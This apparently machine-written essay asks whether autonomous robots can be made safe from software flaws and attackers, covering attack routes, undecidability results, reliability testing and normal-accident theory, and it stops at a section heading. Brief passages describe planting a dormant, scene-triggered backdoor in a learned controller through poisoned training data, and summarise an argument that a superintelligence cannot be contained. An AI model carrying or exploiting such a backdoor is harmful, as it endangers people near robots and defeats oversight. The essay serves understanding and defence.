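# Can autonomous robots be made safe from bugs and attackers, or is failure inevitable?

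## The question and the argument for inevitable failure

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, uses software to choose its actions, and carries them out without a person directing each movement. Examples include self-driving cars, warehouse carriers, some drones, robot vacuum cleaners and the humanoid machines now on sale. Because software controls how these robots move, a bug or an attacker who gains access to the software can injure someone. Engineers, security researchers and military analysts disagree about how far anyone can control this danger. Some argue that machines this complex, connected and programmable will eventually fail dangerously, whatever their makers do. Others reply that careful engineering and limits on what robots may do alone keep the risk acceptably small.

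The dispute depends on the meanings of a few words that people often use interchangeably. A *flaw*, or bug, is a mistake in a system's design, code or settings. A flaw is also a *vulnerability* if someone can use it to make the system do what its owner does not want, and using it this way is called *exploiting* it. A *failure* occurs when the system does not do what it should, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A *dangerous failure* is one that can injure or kill. A robot is *safe* if the rate and severity of harm stay below a stated limit under stated conditions of use. For example, a hospital robot that is safe on a level ward may be unsafe near a staircase. Safe cannot sensibly mean free of all failure, because no system is secure or reliable in an absolute sense, as a text on InformIT, a technology publisher's site, points out.

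### How a flaw becomes an injury

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers. The bottom layer contains the motors, the power supply and sensors such as cameras and laser scanners. The second contains the operating system and the middleware, which carries messages between the robot's programs. The third contains the programs that recognise objects, plan a path and compute commands for the motors. In newer robots, a *learned controller*, a neural network trained on data, does some or all of this work. The top layer is the online service that sends out updates, gathers data and trains new models. All robots that run the same software or depend on the same online service form a *fleet*.

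A robot's computer sends its results to motors, whereas an office computer shows them to a person. The robot's movement then changes what its sensors pick up next, so an error can grow before anyone corrects it. For example, a warehouse carrier might be travelling towards a worker at 2 metres per second while a timing flaw makes its planning program use camera images that are half a second old. The carrier is then a metre closer to the worker than the program calculates. If the plan left a margin of 60 centimetres, the carrier hits the worker, even though its camera and brakes work perfectly.

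An attacker can enter at any layer, and Feng and colleagues trace three routes. False signals to a laser scanner can make the robot brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist. An intruder on the robot's internal message network can issue a speed command that bypasses the planning software. Corrupted training data can plant a behaviour in a learned controller that stays dormant until a particular scene triggers it, perhaps months later and far from where the tampering took place. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies bearing on humanoid security and found that the weaknesses cluster where one subsystem passes data to another.

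### The argument in five steps

The shortest version of the argument is the Finnish security researcher Mikko Hyppönen's slogan "If it's smart, it's vulnerable". F-Secure's *Hypponen's Law* expands this to the claim that people can hack anything people can program. The full argument has five steps.

1. **Complex programs contain flaws.** Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, estimates in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* that poorly written software has as many as one bug per 1,000 lines. Five million lines of such code could hold 5,000. Most of those bugs give an attacker nothing, but some are vulnerabilities.
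2. **Connection lets strangers reach the flaws.** Robots have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a channel for updates. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two ways to take full control of a commercial humanoid, one of them over Bluetooth. Humanoids also work in hospitals and public halls, where anyone can walk up to them.
3. **A programmable machine can do anything its hardware allows.** The maker's program is one of many that the machine could run. Whoever replaces it gains the full speed, strength and reach of the motors.
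4. **Attackers and time are plentiful.** Defenders have to get every update right, while an attacker needs a single slip, as Weird Things' *why autonomous killer robots are inevitable* (2015) puts the imbalance. Schneier adds that on the internet everyone faces the best attacker in the world, because that person builds the tool that the others then use.
5. **So dangerous failure will come.** Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the fullest statement of this conclusion: better design and testing can reduce the risk in complex systems, but over a long enough time failures are inevitable.

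Scharre, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches the fifth step even without an attacker. He relies on a theory of accidents in complex systems, in which small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Computer scientists have added proofs of limits on what program checkers can decide and what testing can show.

None of these writers concludes that people should give up on robots. The blogger at Weird Things wants armed robots built with great care. Schneier wants regulation and some machines kept off the internet. Scharre prefers to pair human judgement with automation. The fifth step also does not strictly follow from the other four. A flaw that a stranger can reach may be unable to hurt anybody, and a failure may never happen, even over a long time, if its chance keeps shrinking.

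### The case for acceptable risk

The opposing argument starts from the fact that nobody can build an airliner that never fails, yet people fly because crashes are rare. On this view, a robot should be judged by whether it does less harm than whatever would otherwise do the job. Scharre himself gives a figure for human drivers, who were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States when he wrote.

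Even if flaws are inevitable, their number can be reduced. Sloan (2008), in *Bugs, errors, risks*, accepts that error-free software is impossible but notes that error rates differ widely and that good engineering practice lowers them. Schneier also concedes that well-written software exists, for instance in aircraft electronics. It is slow and expensive to produce, and most buyers prefer cheap products with many features, so his figure of one bug per 1,000 lines reflects buyers' choices as well as a technical limit. Small, critical programs can also undergo *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, cite surveys of banking systems and electricity meters in which most actual security failures came from ordinary blunders in design and management.

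The two sides disagree most directly about what a hijacked machine can do, because the designer chooses the hardware. A motor too weak to break a bone stays too weak even when an attacker controls it. Engineers can add an *independent limit*, which is a bound on speed, force, area or energy that the main software cannot change. They can also use *isolation*, which divides a system into parts so that control of one gives no control of the others. A *safety filter* is software that alters commands before they reach the motors, to keep the robot out of unsafe states. Many machines also have a *safe state*, a condition they can enter when something goes wrong. A vacuum cleaner can just stand still, though a drone in mid-air has no option that simple.

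Limiting a system's autonomy also limits the damage a flaw can do. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it, and compares three weapons that hunt enemy radars, supposing they all have the same faulty targeting software. A missile fired at a radar that a person has chosen searches a small area for a short time. A weapon that circles for more than two and a half hours looking for its own target could hit one wrong target. A drone that carries several missiles and needs no human approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. *Machine Failing* (2024) also cites encouraging studies of the US Navy's submarines and nuclear aircraft carriers, whose crews run complex systems with excellent safety results.

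The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a robot has three safeguards, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. All three will fail together one time in a million if their failures are independent, but one time in 100 if a single cause disables them all. Designers are poor judges of which case they are in. Driscoll warns in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that they dismiss failures as "not credible" when the real probability is far above what the requirements permit.

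### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Much of the disagreement comes from a word that can stand for at least four claims.

One claim is that every robot has a flaw, and few specialists would dispute this for a robot that runs a large program. According to Vice's *Patching is failing as a security paradigm*, every piece of software contains undiscovered vulnerabilities. Judging the claim requires evidence about code, such as bug counts, audits and the results of attempted break-ins. But a robot can have a flaw for its whole working life without ever meeting the conditions that trigger it.

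The claim that *some robot will fail some day* predicts an event, so it needs evidence about chance and exposure. If a robot has a constant yearly chance *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*, which approaches certainty as *t* grows. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, though, a single robot takes about 6,900 years to reach a 50% chance of failing. If repairs also halve the yearly chance every year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 1 in 5,000, however long the robot runs. The chance may never decline this way for software that changes every month, since each update can introduce new flaws.

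*Some failure will be dangerous.* The evidence for this claim has to be physical: how heavy and fast the robot is, who stands near it, and which limits still hold after the software has failed. Software flaws are a poor guide to physical danger. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) lists vacuum cleaners that could command one another among the latest discoveries, yet rates the practical risk to most British households as small. In 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid, but this is only mildly reassuring because few humanoids were then working among the public.

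The claim that would justify keeping robots off the streets is that their harm will exceed what people should accept. Facts about software cannot establish this claim. It requires an estimate of total harm, a comparison with the alternatives and a judgement about where the limit should lie. Showing that failure is inevitable is not enough, since most societies permit cars even though fatal crashes are practically inevitable.

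If robot failures cause unacceptable harm, some of those failures must be dangerous, and any failure caused by software must come from a flaw. But a flaw need not cause a failure, a failure need not be dangerous, and a dangerous failure need not cause unacceptable harm. Proof that all software has flaws therefore doesn't settle whether robots will fail, whether those failures will be dangerous, or whether the harm will be unacceptable.

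### Accident and attack

Engineers can measure how often chance failures occur, such as bearings wearing out or stray particles flipping bits in memory, and a spare part helps because two sound parts seldom break at the same time. *Schneider on Security* contrasts these failures with attacks, whose number depends on what attackers stand to gain.

An attacker can also search for the rare case, so low odds of an accidental failure don't protect against a deliberate one. Suppose one camera image in a trillion leads a robot's software to overlook a pedestrian. A camera that takes 30 images a second would capture such an image by chance about once in a thousand years. Someone who works out what the image looks like could hold it up at a crossing the same day.

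Anderson and Needham describe the two situations as programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by bad luck, and programming Satan's, where an opponent makes them go wrong at the worst moment. Their evidence comes from cryptographic protocols, which computers use to prove their identity to each other. A protocol may have only two to five messages, making it much smaller than a robot's software. Yet specialists took twelve years to notice a disastrous flaw in one published protocol and seventeen to find an attack on another, which Needham had helped to design.

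Feng and colleagues observe that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same error in a robot's perception. A cap on speed therefore helps against both. A calculation based on how often reflections occur covers only accidental errors.

### One fleet, two kinds of failure

The size of a fleet matters because even rare failures add up. If each of 100,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure in a given year, the expected number of failures is 10 a year, though this average can mislead.

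If the robots fail independently, the chance of a year with no failures is (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, which is very nearly e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. The chance of at least one failure that year is therefore about 99.995 per cent, and the first will probably come within a few months.

Now suppose the whole risk comes from a *shared flaw*, one present in every copy of the robot, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance each year that something triggers it in all of them. Each owner faces the same risk as before, but the risk to the fleet as a whole is different.

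| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with none | about 1 in 22,000 | 9,999 in 10,000 |
| Typical spread (standard deviation) | about 3 | about 1,000 |
| Chance of more than 30 in a year | below 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000, and then all 100,000 |

Hospitals can treat ten injuries spread over a year, and investigators can learn from each, but neither is possible when 100,000 machines fail in the same hour. The safety record is also far less informative when the machines share a flaw. A fleet with this flaw has a 99.9 per cent chance of having no accidents in its first decade, so a clean record over that time barely distinguishes it from a fleet without the flaw.

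Scharre notes that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas identical machines can. Machines have failed like this without any attacker. Bellovin (2010) describes how, in January 1990, a telephone switch on the AT&T network failed, recovered and sent out a message that it was back in service. The message triggered a bug in neighbouring switches, caused by one misplaced statement in the code, which made them crash if two calls then arrived within a hundredth of a second. Their backup processors had the same bug, and each restart sent out another message.

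The figure of 1 in 10,000 is unreliable when there is an attacker, because past failure rates don't determine when somebody will find the flaw and decide to use it. In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) calls a vulnerability that opens every system of a type at once a "class break". One skilled person works out the attack and writes software that repeats it. The update system used to repair a fleet carries a similar risk. Tesla sent a security fix to all its Model S cars overnight in September 2016, and in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* Schneier asks what vulnerabilities the update feature itself might open.

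Makers can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few robots first, or by running different software on different machines. But Bellovin (2016) cautions that separately written programs still tend to share bugs, because the specification may be wrong or because different programmers misunderstand the same point.

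## 1936 to 1993: what no checker can decide and no test can show

A maker who wants to know whether a robot's software is safe can analyse the code, or run it and see what happens. People who consider dangerous failure inevitable often cite the limits of both methods. Analysis has a logical limit that faster computers won't remove. Testing is limited by time, because the rarer a failure is, the longer it takes to learn how often it happens.

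### A program that defeats its checker

*On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) described an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. This *Turing machine* can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can, given enough time. Turing proved that some yes-or-no questions about such machines are *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case in a finite time. One is whether a given program will ever print a given symbol.

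Textbooks usually credit Turing with a closely related result about the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. The 1936 paper contains neither the name nor the usual proof, as *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) points out, although the printing question translates easily into the halting question. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, partly supports the view that Martin Davis named the problem, and apparently first stated it, in a 1958 book.

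Engineers care about halting because programs often fail by stopping when they should continue, or by getting stuck in a loop. If a robot's planning program gets stuck, its last command to the wheels may stay in effect. Running a program can show that it stops but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one.

To prove that no cleverer check always works, suppose that somebody has written one. Call it H. Given any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input, or even take itself. Now use H as a component of a new program, D, which works like this:

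1. D receives the text of some program P.
2. D runs H to find out whether P stops when P receives its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text, H's answer is always wrong. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Everything in D except H is ordinary programming, so H is the part that cannot exist. Any real checker must give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some programs.

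### From halting to overspeeding and viruses

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the halting result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text. A checker can easily find out whether a program contains a particular instruction, but no checker can determine in every case whether the program will ever reach it.

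The proof shows that a checker for the new property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever command a robot to exceed 2 metres per second. To find out whether some program P stops, one could write a second program that runs P with the motors disconnected, then reconnects them and commands 3 metres per second. The second program breaks the speed limit if P stops, and otherwise never reaches that command. The speed checker would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no checker can do for every P.

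Fred Cohen (1984) applied the same kind of reasoning to security in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen supposed that a perfect virus detector existed, then sketched a program that it would always misclassify. The program runs the detector on itself before doing anything else. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector classifies it as harmless, the program infects other files, so the detector has missed a virus.

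Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, found that watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, does not make virus detection reliable. A compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, can legitimately produce a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition. Cohen also proved that no program can always tell whether two mutated copies of a virus are equivalent, and concluded that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

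Yet Cohen accepted that some detection scheme exists for any particular virus. If every copy of a virus starts with the line 1234567, a computer can refuse to run files that start with it. The virus's author can change the line to 123456, and the defender can then look for that. Cohen suggested that users might put up with false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number of others. Evans notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector that blocks every program misses no virus, though nobody would buy it. The theorem rules out only a detector that never raises a false alarm and never misses a virus.

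### The villain at the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler applied these results to robots in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), responding to engineers who hoped to program the laws of war into autonomous weapons. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past installs software to control a railway switch. On some date or after some sequence of signals, the software might send a trolley onto a track where people are working. She hands over the complete source code, and a robot must use it to decide whether to release her or keep her in custody. The right choice depends only on the code, yet no algorithm can choose correctly for every program she might have written.

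Control software has deadlines, so Englert and colleagues also consider switch software that is guaranteed to finish quickly, in a time proportional to the length of its input. Checking that such software is safe for every possible input is still as hard as the halting problem. Given any program B, one can build a switch controller that receives an input of length *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of B, and then finishes. If B has stopped within those steps, the controller sends the trolley towards the workers. The controller always meets its deadline, but some input makes it dangerous if and only if B eventually stops.

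Englert and colleagues admit that such cases might be rare and contrived, because an undecidability proof needs only one program on which a checker fails. They also worry that armies will misuse the theorem by excusing a robot's crime as a provably unavoidable exception. They would prefer that nobody build lethal autonomous weapons. For intelligent machines in general, they recommend that regulators require a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. This recommendation is consistent with their impossibility proof, since a maker has to supply a proof for only one program.

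*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) reaches a more sweeping conclusion, about a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program that runs an arbitrary calculation in isolation and then harms people. The program does harm if and only if the calculation stops, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

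How much this means for robots depends on the definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. A strategy that blocks every harmful action and a few harmless ones does not meet this definition, though it might suit a hospital well. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that engineers verify more restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence under such restrictions could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change. A robot that carries goods in a warehouse can do its job with a restricted program.

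To show how hard prediction is, they describe the hunt for the *busy beaver*, the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of states. The best machine then known with five working states ran for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. No general method can decide whether any given Turing machine will stop, but people were able to settle these by working through them one type at a time.

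### A limiter that needs no prediction

The theorems establish that for every checker there is a program it fails on. No single program with a fixed input makes every checker fail, though people sometimes read the theorems that way. The program either stops or runs forever, so a checker that always outputs "stops" or one that always outputs "runs forever" is right about it. People need a proof to know which one to trust. In any given system of axioms, some programs can't be proved either to stop or to run forever, but a robot maker can choose not to use them.

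Makers can also forbid constructions that make programs hard to analyse, such as loops with no fixed number of repetitions. They can reject every program they have not proved safe, though this rules out some safe ones. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) recommends that a tool for proving that programs stop be allowed to answer "unknown" as well as yes or no. The halting theorem doesn't forbid such a tool, because the tool need not settle every case. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by the same three researchers, describes one that handles more than 20,000 lines of code and reports trials on device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls its hardware.

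Proving a safety property of one part of a robot may require knowing little about the rest. For example, suppose planning software of any size sends a requested speed *v* to a small speed limiter, which passes *v* on if it is at least −1 and at most 1 metre per second, and otherwise outputs 0. The output is either *v*, which is within the limits, or 0, which is too. It therefore never exceeds 1 metre per second in either direction, whether *v* comes from sound software, a bug, a neural network or an intruder.

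Small changes to the rule can break the proof. A programmer who wants to slow the robot instead of stopping it might write a version that looks at least as good: if *v* is above 1, output 1; if *v* is below −1, output −1; otherwise pass *v* on. But some operations, such as dividing zero by zero, produce a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is above or below a number is false, so the second rule passes it straight to the motors. The first rule outputs 0, because the value fails its test for being within limits. Trying to prove the second rule correct for all inputs will reveal the error.

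Rice's theorem still applies to the planning software, so nobody can write a checker that predicts every speed request from every possible planner. The limiter makes those predictions unnecessary, because a checker can accept only robots whose motor commands all pass through the approved limiter. Whether they do depends on how the software is put together, not on what the planner will do. Evans describes a similar approach to viruses, in which a computer can redirect a suspicious program's changes to a temporary copy and later discard them, without predicting whether the program will alter files.

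The proof covers only the limiter's output. If the planner freezes, no request arrives, so the designer needs a timer that commands a stop. Somebody must also make sure that an intruder can't replace the limiter, that the motors obey it and that 1 metre per second is slow enough. Not every danger can be expressed as a number at the output. A robot that moves gently can still hand a patient the wrong medicine, and the motor commands don't include the facts about the patient needed to detect the mistake. The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues is stronger in such cases, where safety depends on the state of the world.

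A real computer has finite memory, and therefore finitely many possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, someone could find out which by running it long enough, but in practice this is hopeless for all but the smallest programs. Evans gives the example of a cheap computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2^131,072 possible states, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

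### How long a test must run

If nobody can prove a robot's software safe, the maker can still run it for a long time and count the failures. The calculation starts from a constant rate of dangerous failure, λ per hour. The chance of no failure in *t* hours is then *e*^(−λ*t*). Suppose a robot has run for *t* hours without a dangerous failure and its maker wants to claim that the rate is below λ. If the true rate were λ or more, a clean run this long would have had a probability of at most *e*^(−λ*t*). The maker picks a confidence level *C*, such as 95 per cent, and runs the test until this probability has fallen to 1 − *C*. Setting *e*^(−λ*t*) = 1 − *C* and solving for *t* gives

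*t* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ.

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must last about 3/λ. For 99 per cent, it must last about 4.6/λ. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples in its tables for engineers. The times at 95 per cent confidence are as follows.

| Claimed limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | 10,000 machines |
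|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10 million (10^−7) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion (10^−9) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

The demand in the bottom row is reasonable for a large fleet. If 100,000 robots worked around the clock and each failed dangerously at a rate of 10^−9 per hour, the fleet would have about one dangerous failure a year. At a rate of 10^−4 per hour, it would have ten every hour.

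In 1993 Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this the centre of their case against statistical proof of safety in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They were concerned with aircraft and nuclear reactors, for which engineers traditionally demanded a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 over one to ten hours. Their main example requires 10^−9 for a ten-hour mission, which is stricter than the bottom row of the table. If 10,000 copies were tested until one failed, the test would take 114 years on average. Waiting for three failures, which gives a more trustworthy estimate, would take 342 years.

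Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to measure how fast programs improve as programmers remove their bugs, and projected the trend forward. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on 0.08 per cent after they removed the sixth. They calculated from this trend that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

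Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another 1993 article, which Ladkin and Littlewood consider one of the two canonical works on the subject, along with Butler and Finelli's. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failure. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible to that person beforehand, the chance that the program will run another *s* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so a robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, judging by its record alone.

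Even these figures assume that the robot will meet the same mixture of inputs in use as in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "the same" means identical. They discuss a customer with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, seemingly far more than the standard requires. But almost no sequence of inputs from start-up to shut-down occurs twice, so they cannot see how the customer could show that future use will match the logs. They also describe software that, according to its developer, did not depend on satellite navigation in any way. When assessors jammed the satellite signal, the software soon stopped working properly.

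Attackers make this condition even harder to meet. A particular combination of inputs can switch some critical software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. That combination might never occur in years of ordinary operation, but an insider who knows it could disable the software almost continually.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have long built very reliable hardware from moderately reliable parts by installing several copies and taking a majority vote of their outputs. They could do the same with three programs. Suppose three teams each write a version that fails on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the probability that a particular pair fails together is 10^−6 × 10^−6. There are three pairs, so the system fails on about 3 inputs in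 a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one input per second this comes to about 1 chance in 100 million per hour. Testers would only have to show that each version meets the much easier target of one in a million, and they could then calculate the system's failure rate by multiplication.

Butler and Finelli point out that without the assumption of independence, the hourly chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

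John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions were reliable, failing on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average. If failures at this average rate were independent, two or more versions should have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and on a few of these as many as eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed this.

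Versions can fail together even if their programmers never copied from one another, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. If 1 per cent of inputs are tricky, and each version fails on 7 per cent of those and none of the rest, then each version fails on 0.07 per cent of all inputs, the same average as in the experiment. Even if the versions fail independently among the tricky inputs, two of them fail together on 0.01 × 0.07 × 0.07 of all inputs, or 49 in a million. The usual calculation, which multiplies the two overall averages, gives about 0.5 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100.

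In this example, three voting versions would still fail only about a fifth as often as one. But a maker who assumed that the versions fail independently would tell a regulator that they would fail less than one four-hundredth as often.

Even if a maker's own versions, written by professionals with different tools, really are independent, that is hard to show. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and, because of a common error, fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Testers could easily conclude that the versions are independent and put the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the real rate is more than 300 times higher. To establish that joint failures are rare enough, testers have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

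Critics disputed the credibility of the early experiments, and student programs with failure rates near 1 in 1,000 are far less reliable than flight software needs to be. Butler and Finelli concede that such experiments can't reveal how very reliable programs behave. They conclude that although an experiment can show that the independence assumption fails, no feasible experiment can show that it holds where makers most need it.

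### Ways to shorten the wait

By the same formula, modest targets need much less testing. A limit of 10^−4 failures per hour takes 30,000 hours to test, which 100 robots can complete in 300 hours, or under two weeks. At that rate, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year could fail once every five years on average. That would be intolerable if each failure could kill, but it may be quite acceptable if the robot only stops in a corridor. A modest target is therefore useful when something outside the software, such as a weak motor, keeps software failures from being dangerous.

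Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that safety engineers should use such modest figures more often. Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes a system in which a program and a mechanical part back each other up. The mechanical part has a 1 in 100 probability of failure, and a third component, which has no backup, has a 1 in 100,000 probability. Analysts often enter a tiny failure probability for the software, such as 10^−31. The program and the mechanical part then seem never to fail together, so the money for improvements goes to the third component. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the probability that both fail together is 1 in 10,000, ten times that of the third component failing, and the money should go to the program and the mechanical part instead.

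Some functions are also small enough to test on every possible input. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests per second on each processor core while analysing a control algorithm already in service. At that rate, a 32-core computer could test all of the roughly 134 million input combinations for a function that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals in less than four hours. The function's output must depend only on its current inputs, and testers need a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer. A function that decides when to trigger an emergency stop might be testable this way, but a program that interprets camera images would not be. Ashmore accepts that millions of hours of testing are barely plausible for software that must run continuously.

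Testers can also trigger a rarely used function far more often than normal use would, which makes it easier to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an emergency stop fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 successful stops in a row, according to Ladkin and Littlewood's tables. At one a minute, this takes three weeks. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for a system that receives one input a month, testers could reach the pair's extreme reliability target in 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. Tests of a robot's steering can't be sped up in this way, because steering handles many inputs every second in normal use.

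Makers can add other evidence to a test record. Littlewood and Strigini's even chance applies to someone who knows only the program's test record. Suppose instead that a proof and a review of the design justify 99 per cent confidence that the program has no dangerous flaw, and that it then runs for *t* hours without failing. It can fail in the next *t* hours only if it has a flaw. If a flawed program has a chance *x* of surviving any period of *t* hours, the chance that it survives the first period and fails in the second is *x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 1/4. The chance of a dangerous failure in the next *t* hours is therefore at most 0.01 × 1/4 ÷ 0.99, or about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 2 for the test record alone.

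The result depends heavily on the 99 per cent, which is a judgement about how often proofs and reviews like these are wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood think knowledge of a program's design is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. Butler and Finelli doubt that experiments could ever show which development method produces the most reliable software at the extreme levels of reliability they discuss. An engineer choosing between voting versions and formal verification for such a system has to rely on extrapolation or on reasoning that has not been tested by experiment.

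Updates add a further difficulty, because a failure-free record applies only to the version of the software that was running. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots working around the clock and changes their software every month. Each version runs for about 7.3 million hours in total. Even with no failures, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4 in 10 million per hour, a limit some 400 times weaker than 1 in a billion. Ten years of monthly updates would give no stronger result for the current version, unless the company could show that its changes did not affect safety.

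If the company kept the speed limiter unchanged while updating everything else, the limiter's failure-free hours would accumulate, but each new planner would send it a different mixture of requests. That would break Ladkin and Littlewood's condition that future inputs must match past ones. The two-case proof covers every value of *v*, so it remains valid after an update to the planner.

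## From 1984: accidents in complex systems, and organisations that avoid them

A proof or a long test run usually covers a single program, but many serious accidents come from how machines, software and people interact, sometimes when every part has worked as designed. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and extended it to many industries in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Scharre uses this theory to conclude that complex robots will eventually fail. A rival group of researchers replied that some organisations run equally hazardous systems with hardly any accidents.

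### Complexity, coupling and a grid

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises the theory, starting from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Engineers therefore add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that nobody foresaw, defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators. Perrow calls this a *system accident*, or normal accident. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, and such accidents may still be rare. *Component failure accidents*, in which a part breaks and the consequences are easy to foresee, are far more common, and Perrow considers them preventable.

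Two properties make a system prone to system accidents. One is *interactive complexity*, where parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can show up far from its cause. On an assembly line, by contrast, a broken station holds up the stations after it, and the cause is obvious. Perrow calls systems like the assembly line *linear*. Unplanned interactions are hard to find by testing because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, which testers might work through, but about 3.9 million sets of four.

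The other property is *tight coupling*, or little slack between the parts. Steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and broken parts have few substitutes, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace a sick lecturer or the class can wait a week. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers can easily understand why it is failing and still be unable to stop it.

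Perrow combines the two properties in a grid, with system accidents most likely in the top right cell.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also need central control, because responses must be fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But they need local control too, because when something goes wrong in a complex system, only the operators nearest the trouble can work out what is happening. Perrow doubts that an organisation can have both at once. If an accident could kill hundreds of people, he recommends redesigning the system, scaling it down or giving it up.

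### Three Mile Island

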